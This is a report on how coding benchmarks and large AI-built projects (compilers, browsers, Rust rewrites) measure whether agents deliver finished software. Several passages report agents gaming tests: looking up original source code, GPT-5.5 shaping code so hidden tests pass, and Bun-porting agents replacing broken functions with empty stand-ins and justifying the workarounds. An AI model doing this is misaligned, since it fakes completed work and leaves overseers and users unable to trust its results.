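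With this specification, the builder can run the original to find out how it handles an empty file or a strange option, but the builder still has to come up with those cases itself. After the build, the researchers run hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, to compare the copy's behaviour with the original's.

A program counts as "resolved" only if it passes all of its tests. To count as "almost resolved," it must pass at least 95%, which allows up to 38 failures for a program with 770 tests. Those failures might all concern one rare option or result from a basic flaw in the design, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably track the share of functionality that works.

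In May 2026, none of nine models resolved any of the programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, almost resolved 3% of them. By autumn, copies of the leaderboard on other sites listed Claude Opus 5.5 at about 70% almost resolved and 18.5% resolved. These figures are second-hand, and they may not be strictly comparable with the May results because the original nine models ran in a deliberately minimal harness. If the figures are right, Opus 5.5 brought about 140 of the 200 programs to 95% and completed 37, or roughly a quarter of those it had nearly finished.

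Some people thought complete success was impossible for any builder, and the post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reached that conclusion. Yang and colleagues had checked all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented command. The later results, if accurate, show that complete success is possible on the programs that Opus 5.5 resolved. The question remains open for the rest, because a single faulty test is enough to make a perfect score impossible.

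Cheating could instead make the scores too high. In a separate experiment with internet access, a panel of models flagged 20 to 36% of the runs by the three stronger models tested, mostly for looking up the original source code. The main benchmark therefore blocks the internet, but Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the tests even without it. Snorkel found related behavior on its own benchmark, where GPT-5.5 planned to make its code accept several likely names for a setting so that "hidden tests can declare the schema naturally". This may have been harmless, but it was done to pass the tests rather than to help the user.

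Models may also have memorized the source code of well-known programs. When Yang and colleagues required models to use a different programming language from the original, two Claude models did noticeably worse and three GPT models did better. Simple copying does not easily explain these mixed results, but memorization could still have helped.

### A larger budget for the same kind of work

The poor May results partly reflect how little work the agents did. They ended 98.1% of the runs themselves, before reaching any limit. GPT-5.4 could have worked for six hours on each program, but it used a median of 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one step, so its attempts were close to one-shot demos. Claude Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program.

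*MirrorCode* sets a similar task with far larger budgets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR, which tests what AI agents can do. The agent has to reproduce each of 25 programs without the original source code or the internet. The copy's output has to match the original's exactly, including on tests that the agent never sees. One run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

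Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would have needed two to 17 weeks. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing dates.

That copy would count as a failure under the strict ProgramBench rule, but for most purposes it is a finished replacement for the part of gotree that the tests cover. A strict score can therefore understate what an agent has delivered, while a demo overstates it. A buyer would need to look at the failed test to know whether the strict score understates the work.

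Opus 4.7 resolved nothing on *ProgramBench* but came within one test of rebuilding gotree when it spent 66 times as much. The programs, tests and harnesses differed, so the larger budget may not explain the whole difference. But the ProgramBench scores from May don't show the limit of what the model could build with that budget.

Memorisation could also have affected Epoch AI's results, since most of the target programs are public. Its researchers screened the programs for signs that models knew the code. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on others with evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed.

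A more basic limit of both benchmarks is that every detail of the program's behaviour has already been decided. The customer who asks for a task board in one line has made few of those decisions, so even an agent that can copy a program perfectly still has to find out what the customer wants.

### Comparing the two leaderboards

Several models have scores on both *Vibe Code Bench* and *ProgramBench*. The Opus 5.5 row uses November's stricter web-app rule and the second-hand *ProgramBench* figures.

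| Model | Web apps: average share of workflows passed | Rebuilt programs: at least 95% of tests | Rebuilt programs: all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.5% | about 70% | 18.5% |

The web-app column gives partial credit and the last column does not, so the table does not show that Opus 5.5 finishes web apps four times as often as command-line programs. An app with seven of ten workflows working counts as 70% in the web-app average, while a program that passes 769 of 770 tests adds nothing to the last column.

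In the March results, the five best models passed about 56% of workflows on average, and 8.8% of their apps were perfect. If we judged web apps as strictly as rebuilt programs, these models' score would drop from about 56% to about 9%. We can't tell how the December leaders would score on that scale, because an average of 83.5% could include many perfect apps or few.

The number of tests also differs. A web app in the test set has between nine and ten workflows on average. If each one passed independently, a builder would need a success rate of 93% per workflow for an even chance of a perfect app. With 770 tests, it would need 99.91% per test. Failures cluster, as the earlier example with 100 requirements showed, so the second figure is too high. Still, a model's software can look nearly finished on one scale and far from finished on the other, even if the model is no worse at the second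 kind of work.

The rise in both scores is more informative than the gap between them. If the copied figures are right, the share of programs that reached 95% rose from 2.5% with Opus 4.6 to about 70% with Opus 5.5. Within months, the spring results were out of date as evidence that models cannot build whole programs.

### Working code and secure code

A high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that the software is safe to expose to strangers. *ProgramBench* compares inputs with outputs, and every workflow in *Vibe Code Bench* follows an honest customer.

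Such tests also detect overly strict access rules more easily than overly loose ones. Of the failures that Tran and colleagues classified, 14.8% arose because an app refused something it should have allowed, most often because the rules about who may read or change which database records were badly configured. The testing agent noticed these failures because they stopped it from completing its task. A rule that is too loose doesn't stop the agent, so an app can pass every workflow while one customer's cards are open to all the others. A builder could even raise its score by removing the rules altogether.

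*AgentSWE* contains a little evidence about loose rules. In 14 of the 33 runs that delivered new features, the product allowed a change that it should have refused, such as repeating an operation that must run only once. Although this isn't the same as a hole that an attacker can use, in both cases the code does what the user asks but fails to block what nobody should be able to do.

To measure the security gap, researchers have to test working code separately for vulnerabilities. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard with one score for working code and another for secure code. Its *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 leads on both, which fits the general factor that Zhu found in other benchmarks. But a buyer needs to know how often the model's working code is insecure, and its rank doesn't show that.

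Memorization especially complicates security scores, because a model may have been trained on the published fix for a known vulnerability and reproduce it without identifying the flaw. An agent can also rewrite a memorized fix until it no longer resembles the original, so Endor Labs also examines the sequence of edits.

### Which parts of the gap have closed

For a web app with a page of clear requirements, most of the visible gap closed between March and December 2026. Someone who sees a current leading model produce such an app can expect most of its ordinary functions to work, an expectation that would probably have been wrong in the spring. Premise 4, the claim that a model's demo is only loosely linked to its other abilities, is now weaker for this kind of work.

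There is still a gap between software that does most of what it should and software that does all of it. For rebuilt programs, the gap was still wide in autumn, even though a builder could check every detail against the original. Whether the gap matters depends on what is missing. The failed date command in gotree would bother few people, but a missing check on who may delete a board could ruin a company.

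The hidden-case results of *AgentSWE* are harder to apply to current models, because some are now stronger than the ones it tested. The web-app scores suggest that these stronger models would do better. But *AgentSWE* also found a recurring weakness that is hard to see in any demonstration that uses the given examples: work that fits those examples but misses the written requirement. The study would have to be repeated with the leading models of December to show how they perform on the hidden cases.

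There is no comparable sign that the security gap has closed, because the scores that rose fastest do not measure security. All these tests also stop at the first delivery. SlopCodeBench instead follows code through successive checkpoints, and Snorkel AI lists strict success rates on it of only about 14 to 16% for the leading agents.

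## What happens when the first version must be extended and reviewed

Suppose two models each build a task board for one person, Ana, and the two boards look and behave the same. The first model wrote the file name "ana.json" in 30 places, wherever the program loads or saves cards. The second wrote it once, in a function that the rest of the program uses. Later, Ben wants a board too. A developer can add his board to the second program by changing little more than that one function, but in the first program they have to find all 30 places, and if they miss one, the program could save Ben's cards in Ana's file.

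The two programs currently do the same thing, so using the boards won't reveal this difference. Reading the code could, but few viewers of a demo do that. The second design is better only because Ben joined Ana as a user. If she had remained the only one, the 30 file names would have done no harm.

The person who asks for the change usually can't see the problem either. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, collected hundreds of failures from more than 15 applications that people had built with AI. Its *9 Critical Failure Patterns of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that many half-finished apps and hidden bugs arise because users describe what they want in terms of what they see, while agents work on the code. For example, Ana asks for "a board for Ben" without knowing that her name is in the program 30 times.

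### Thirty-six programs that keep changing

Researchers have to ask for changes to measure how well a design handles them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent builds a program from an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new requirement and its code from the previous one. It doesn't get the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its past decisions from the code.

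One of the problems is to build a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third searching by code structure, the fourth automatic fixes, and the fifth Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python throughout the first version will have to rework the program at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

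The requirements specify only the program's external behavior and leave its internal design to the agent. The agent sees some examples but never the tests or their results. Orlanski and colleagues removed any problem that leading agents could solve in a single shot, so the scores come from problems chosen to be difficult.

They score each checkpoint by three standards:

- **Core:** the program passes the tests of behaviour that the new requirement states or shows in an example.
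- **Isolated:** it passes all the tests for the new requirement, including hidden ones for unusual input and error handling.
- **Strict:** it passes all of those and every test from the earlier checkpoints.

The strict standard heavily penalizes early mistakes that go uncorrected. If an agent misses one unusual case at the first of five checkpoints, never notices, and does everything else perfectly, it passes the core tests at all five checkpoints and meets the isolated standard at four. Its strict score is zero because the test for the missed case fails at every checkpoint.

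Two further measures describe the code itself. *Structural erosion* is meant to detect programs in which a few sprawling functions do most of the work. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines and complexity 20, and five functions of 25 lines and complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, for a total of 300, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

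*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One such pattern is writing out a comparison to find the smaller of two numbers when the language has a built-in function for it.

### More code, fewer passes

The paper dates from March 2026, and a revised version covers 15 models up to GPT-5.5. None of them passed every checkpoint of any problem under the strict standard. GPT-5.5 did best, strictly passing 14.8% of checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core score, 67.3%. Averaged over the models, core passes fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Later requirements may be harder, so the agents' earlier decisions may not explain all of the decline.

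Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. For example, in a program for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had grown from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

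People's programs also get messier over time, so Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python projects, from hobby code to major frameworks:

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Hobby projects only | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Agents, average over all checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Hobby projects were about as clean as famous ones, so comparing agents with the best programmers doesn't fully explain the difference between the agents' code and human code. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. It also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs, but that comparison is looser because each agent step added a whole new feature, while each human step covered the changes between two sampled commits, which can be much smaller.

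There is no human comparison for the test scores. Programmers given the same requirements, with no test results and no customer to question, would also miss some unusual cases, but we don't know how many.

The code started out cleaner when the researchers gave three GPT models a prompt that listed the bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as without the prompt. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose code ended cleaner than it began.

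The cleaner code passed no more tests. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's strict passes dropped from 29 checkpoints to 18, and the average for the three models fell by 2.4 percentage points. A second prompt, which told the agent to write a plan first, lowered the average by 3.6 points. The true drops may be smaller, because the paper compares these results with each model's best run under the plain prompt.

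### Seventy per cent or fifteen

The newest leaders do better on the core tests than the models of the spring, but hardly any better by the strict standard. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard for November 2026 lists 34 runs, including these:

| Model and effort setting | Core | Isolated | Strict | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
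| GPT-5.5, high | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 71.9% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.50 | $4.17 |

In the first row, GPT-6 Astra's strict score is 53 points below its core score, mostly because of faults in the feature the agent has just built, not from breaking earlier features. Unusual cases and error handling in the new feature account for 38 of those points, which is the gap between the core and isolated scores. The other 15 points involve earlier requirements, and they include old faults that the agent never fixed as well as regressions.

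Many of the faults were in the first version. GPT-5.5 had at least one strict pass in only half of the 36 problems, so in the other half its first version must have failed at least one test. A viewer who tried only the stated features would often have found nothing wrong, since core passes were most common at the first checkpoint.

A strict failure can also be trivial, like the date command in the rebuilt gotree. The agents had no chance to fix the faults a customer would have reported, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many tests each failed program missed. So 15% is a poor estimate of how often an agent's extended program is useful, though a better one of how often nobody would find anything to fix, at least on problems like these.

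The strict score has also risen far less than scores on other benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints to GPT-5.5's 29, while models went from rebuilding almost no whole programs to rebuilding many. Models may be improving only slowly at keeping every detail right through a series of changes. But an ambiguous test early in a problem would also hold down every model's score at each later checkpoint. The researchers reviewed each problem to confirm that it was solvable in principle, but until some agent completes a few of them, we can't be sure which explanation is right. The list does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

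### Adding to your own app or to someone else's

A falling score doesn't show that the agent's own code is the cause, since later requirements may be harder than early ones. A cleaner test gives the agent the same kind of job on different code. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 web applications based on apps made by users of Replit, an app-building service. Models built apps from scratch, added features to a stable reference version, and added features to apps they had built themselves. An automated tester then used each app as a customer would.

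Adding features to the reference version was easier than building an app from scratch. A sound app already reflects many decisions that the agent would otherwise have to make, and it gives the agent code to imitate. In *Vibe Check*, a later account of the project, Vaezipoor still calls adding features "inherently more difficult" because the agent must first learn the existing code.

When the models extended their own apps instead, seven of the nine did worse, and complete failures became much more common. So a model's success at adding features to good code doesn't reliably predict how well it will extend its own. The result doesn't show that poor design was the cause, because an app that already loses cards will probably still lose them after the agent adds due dates, however well the agent has organised the code.

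The models in the paper often failed to produce a sound first version. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 46% of its attempts completely right. Vaezipoor, who works for Georgian, an investor in Replit, reports that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the from-scratch tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%, on a set of 24 applications. Current models may have less trouble extending their own apps because those apps start with fewer faults, but this is a guess, since the May figures don't cover extensions.

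### Would the maintainers accept it?

So far this report has judged software by what it does. In most established projects, a proposed change, called a pull request, must also satisfy a maintainer. Maintainers are responsible for the code and read a change before merging it into the project.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was an early comparison between code that passes tests and code that is ready to merge. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes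 to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task.

That model is obsolete, and four submissions are a tiny sample. The 26 minutes can also be read either way, because an agent that leaves 26 minutes of work on a 75-minute job hasn't finished it but may have done most of it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on this study by having four real maintainers, from three projects, review 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects. It counts an issue as resolved if the code passes the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, and asked them not to penalise missing tests.

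METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, which suggests that a second reviewer, or the same reviewer on another day, would reject nearly a third of the code already in these projects. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%.

Even on this more generous scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 points lower under human review than under the automated tests. Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

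The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The study is therefore a fair test of one-shot work but not of a supervised agent. METR also found signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that had led the field on release.

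### Basic and tasteful

*Senior SWE-Bench*, the benchmark of demanding changes to open-source projects, replaces the human reviewer with language models so that it can grade newer agents quickly. An agent's *basic* solve rate is the share of its attempts that pass the tests, and its *tasteful* solve rate is the share that also pass four quality checks. These cover whether the code meets a list of points specific to the task, whether it is bloated, whether it follows the project's conventions, and how it compares with an expert's solution.

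The judges are supposed to apply the project's own preferences. If its programmers don't document every function, an agent isn't penalized for doing the same. The bar is also low. In a talk for Snorkel AI, lead researcher Henry Ehrenberg compared it to requiring anything better than a D on a scale from A to F.

Models can rank very differently on the two scores. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that on July 7, 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best basic rate of four models and the worst tasteful rate. Of its working changes, 28% were tasteful, compared with 63% of Claude Fable 5's. Someone who only tried the resulting software would have picked GPT-5.5, the model whose code the judges liked least.

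Three weeks later, most of this contrast had gone. Ehrenberg had run every model three times instead of once, replaced the single judge with a panel of two models from different companies, and counted 95 tasks instead of 88. These are the July 7 scores beside those that Snorkel AI listed for the same four models in late November:

| Model | Basic, July 7 | Tasteful, July 7 | Basic, November | Tasteful, November |
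|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 50.5% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.5 is now second on the basic rate and third on the tasteful rate, where it is a point behind Opus 4.8. The panel was generally a little stricter than the single judge, so leniency doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's tasteful rate nearly doubled. Ehrenberg notes that a judge may favour models from its own maker, and using a panel should reduce that bias. But several things changed at once, and nobody has separated their effects. The July ranking is better evidence about how fragile such judgements are than about GPT-5.5.

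The gap between working and tasteful code remains under the new method. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in late November with a tasteful rate of 39.3%, but its basic rate was 61.8%, so more than a third of its working changes failed a quality check. GPT-6 Astra followed with a tasteful rate of 36.8% and a basic rate of 60%. Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 27.7% and 56.4%, so only about half of its working changes passed.

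Judges may account for some of the gap by marking down good solutions that differ from the expert's. The gap also exists partly because agents don't know the right approach. Each task has a second version with extra guidance on how to solve it, and in July Ehrenberg said that agents had solved all but about five of the 100 tasks with that help.

Other companies have also begun to grade quality. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 51.8% on its widest set of tasks and 13.4% on its hardest, where GPT-5.5 came next with 6.3%. The gap between the two sets shows how much these scores depend on the choice of tasks. Cognition itself sells a coding agent.

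### If AI also does the maintenance

Many of these complaints assume that a person will have to read and change the code. If agents make all the later changes, a 240-line function may not be a problem. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that AI systems may not need the conventions human teams rely on, because they have memorised more than people, have better short-term memory, type faster and cost less. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because good tests and documentation seem useful to anyone as a project grows.

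The data in *SlopCodeBench* support the objection more than the benchmark's name would suggest. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well various features of the code at one checkpoint predicted the results at the next:

| Feature of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
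| Number of lines | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion did not predict whether the agent would pass the next tests, and it accounted for about 3% of the variation in cost. Program length predicted both better. That result is hard to interpret, though, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the requirements may also be hardest.

The experiments are consistent with the correlations. The prompt that cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half did not raise its strict score. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote much tidier code at extra-high effort than at medium effort, but it passed slightly fewer checkpoints and cost four times as much. Tidiness by these measures seems to help an agent very little with the next few changes.

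But the measures miss much of what makes a design good or bad. Ana's file name could appear in 30 short functions without adding to erosion, and a developer would still have to find all 30 when Ben arrived. So the weak correlations show only that sprawling functions don't much hinder an agent over a handful of changes, and other aspects of design may still matter to it. *SlopCodeBench* also stops after eight checkpoints at most, while a product may change for years.

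Snorkel AI also publishes a ranking called LibraryDesignBench, which comes closer to testing design for an AI reader. It measures how well agents can use libraries (reusable code for other programs) written by other agents. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a pass rate of 48.9%. Evidently, writing code that others can build on is still a problem when no people are involved.

The objection also doesn't change the test results, because the strict score depends only on what the program does. An AI maintainer that misses unusual cases leaves a customer with the same faults as a human one would. Nor does the objection apply to the changes that METR's maintainers rejected for breaking other code. Projects may relax their style standards as agents write and review more of the code, but for now, where a person has to approve a change, a rejection over style still prevents delivery.

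AI could also make a bad first design matter less by replacing it. After the document editor Proof launched, people created more than 4,000 documents with it, but repeated crashes locked users out of their work, and the part that let several people edit at once needed a new architecture. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) gave this job to models and human senior engineers, all starting from the same frozen code. The engineers' versions scored 89 and 96, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5.

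This is one job on one codebase, but it suggests that the best agents can now repair a design that its owner would once have been stuck with. If a rewrite is cheap enough, Ana can keep her 30 file names until Ben arrives and then have an agent rewrite the software. The new version would still have to preserve everything users relied on in the old one, including undocumented behaviour.

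## Compilers, browsers and rewrites built largely by AI

In 2026, several companies had agents build or replace very large programs. Anyone who says that coding models can produce only demos has to account for these four:

| Project | Size | Time | Cost of model use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's web browser | over 1 million lines | close to a week | not stated | experiment |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 lines | two weeks | just under $20,000 | experiment |
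| Bun, ported from Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | about $165,000 | in use |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime, ported to Rust | over 800,000 lines of Rust | about 14.5 weeks | about $120,000 | in use |

The figures come from the builders, who all work for companies that sell AI coding tools. Outsiders have checked some of the results, but much less thoroughly than a benchmark would.

### Two demos at large scale

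Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser in January 2026. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how the company organised them. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because most were waiting for access to the file. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Lin's team replaced this system with planners that created tasks, workers that completed them, and a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue. People designed the system and experimented a lot with the prompts, while the agents wrote the browser.

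The announcement started a dispute about how much Cursor had shown. Lin's post gives the number of lines and files, a picture of the browser and a link to the source code, but no test results. The line count is weak evidence, because agents often write the same thing several times. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found that the browser displayed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but the name on the tab was garbled, the buttons had no styling and a huge plus icon floated near one of them. He was still impressed. He had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought he might have been off by three years.

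Browsers have public conformance suites, large sets of tests that check whether a browser follows web standards. Willison had called them "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI. A conformance score would have been much better evidence than a picture. Without one, Cursor's browser is an unusually large demo. The work in Lin's post that came closest to a product was far smaller. An agent made video rendering 25 times faster in an upcoming Cursor product, and the company merged the code.

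Anthropic's compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run, came with better evidence. In February 2026 the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it for the language C, in parallel and without internet access. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

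The "Almost" in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate. Carlini left the code to the agents, but he built the harness and the tests, which took most of his effort. When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let different agents work on different bugs. The method depends on having a second compiler that already works, so it would not help anyone building the first program of its kind.

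Carlini also lists the compiler's limitations. On a PC, Linux starts in an old 16-bit processor mode and limits the code for that stage to 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output was over 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that stage. Two companion programs that turn its output into a runnable file were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's versions for the demo video. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

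Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code. Willison writes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and called it "a competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might produce. That is remarkable for two weeks and $20,000. But a textbook compiler is mainly useful for learning about compilers, and Carlini meant this one as a test of what models can just barely do. He writes that it is not yet a "drop-in replacement for a real compiler".

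Good test results can mislead people into thinking that a compiler can handle large real projects. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, also produced a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any such project.

### Two rewrites that people use

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and people download its command-line tool over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the language Zig, before language models could help. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it to Rust by hand, and says the team would never have done it.

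Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, which produced a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. Two more copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and Sumner had told them to assume the change was wrong.

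The procedure still needed supervision. When the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to clear, they began replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a defence of the rewrite, credits this kind of procedure and dismisses the idea that a single prompt could have done the job.

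Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the old and new versions could run the same tests. The Linux suite had more than 60,000 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code on May 14, 2026, after it passed the whole suite on all six platforms with no tests skipped or deleted.

The 11 days in the headlines end at the merge, before the software reached its users. Sumner writes that he was confident enough then to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using the new Bun on June 17, almost five weeks after the merge. On July 8, other users could still get it only as a preview. Since the merge, the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known regressions that the tests had not caught.

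Most of these regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's developers had put a necessary step inside an assertion, a check meant to catch programming mistakes. In Zig, that step always runs. The agents used a kind of assertion that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the step ran only in the developers' own version. In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it.

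The nineteen known regressions amount to about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. Most users were probably better off. Prisma, a database company, launched a public test version of a service on the new Bun after finding that it handled failures the old one could not. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after switching to the new Bun, and Sumner says that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude Code, so its decision to use the new version is not independent evidence of quality, though it did risk its own product by switching.

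GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust was larger and slower. The runtime is the harness behind the company's coding agent, and it manages sessions, tools and model calls for products such as Visual Studio. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the port, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By his own accounting, the port took about $120,000 of model usage and roughly three weeks of his time.

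GitHub advertised the Rust rewrite of its Copilot runtime as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that let programs in other languages use the runtime. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times faster when it runs as a separate program and six to 21 times faster when it runs inside another program, but running it inside another program is still optional.

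Sumner had replaced everything at once because he thought a gradual rewrite would fill Bun with temporary code. GitHub's team instead ported one component per pull request and published 135 releases along the way, so it could find a faulty component before replacing the rest. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which implies an average of more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. No human read all of Bun's new code either. Sumner read a lot of it beside the original but relied on tests and reviewing agents for the rest.

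The results of the last two projects count as finished products because people depend on them and their owners release new versions. But both products were already finished before the agents started.

### What the old program supplied

When the port began, Bun already had documentation and a large bank of tests, which Frederick Brooks counted as part of the work of turning a program into a product. Sumner wrote Bun's first line in 2021, and by 2026 he and others had settled what it should do. The agents had to preserve that behavior in another language. The $165,000 is therefore the price of translating Bun, not of creating something like it.

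Smaller projects from the same year fit the pattern. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to move about 25,000 lines of a browser project's JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. The developer gave hundreds of small instructions and required the output to match the old engine's byte for byte. In the Hacker News discussion *Bun is being ported from Zig to Rust*, another programmer reports rewriting the database Postgres with AI and passing over 95% of its tests after a month. That programmer found agents exceptionally good at rewrites because the old code provides a working design and something to test against.

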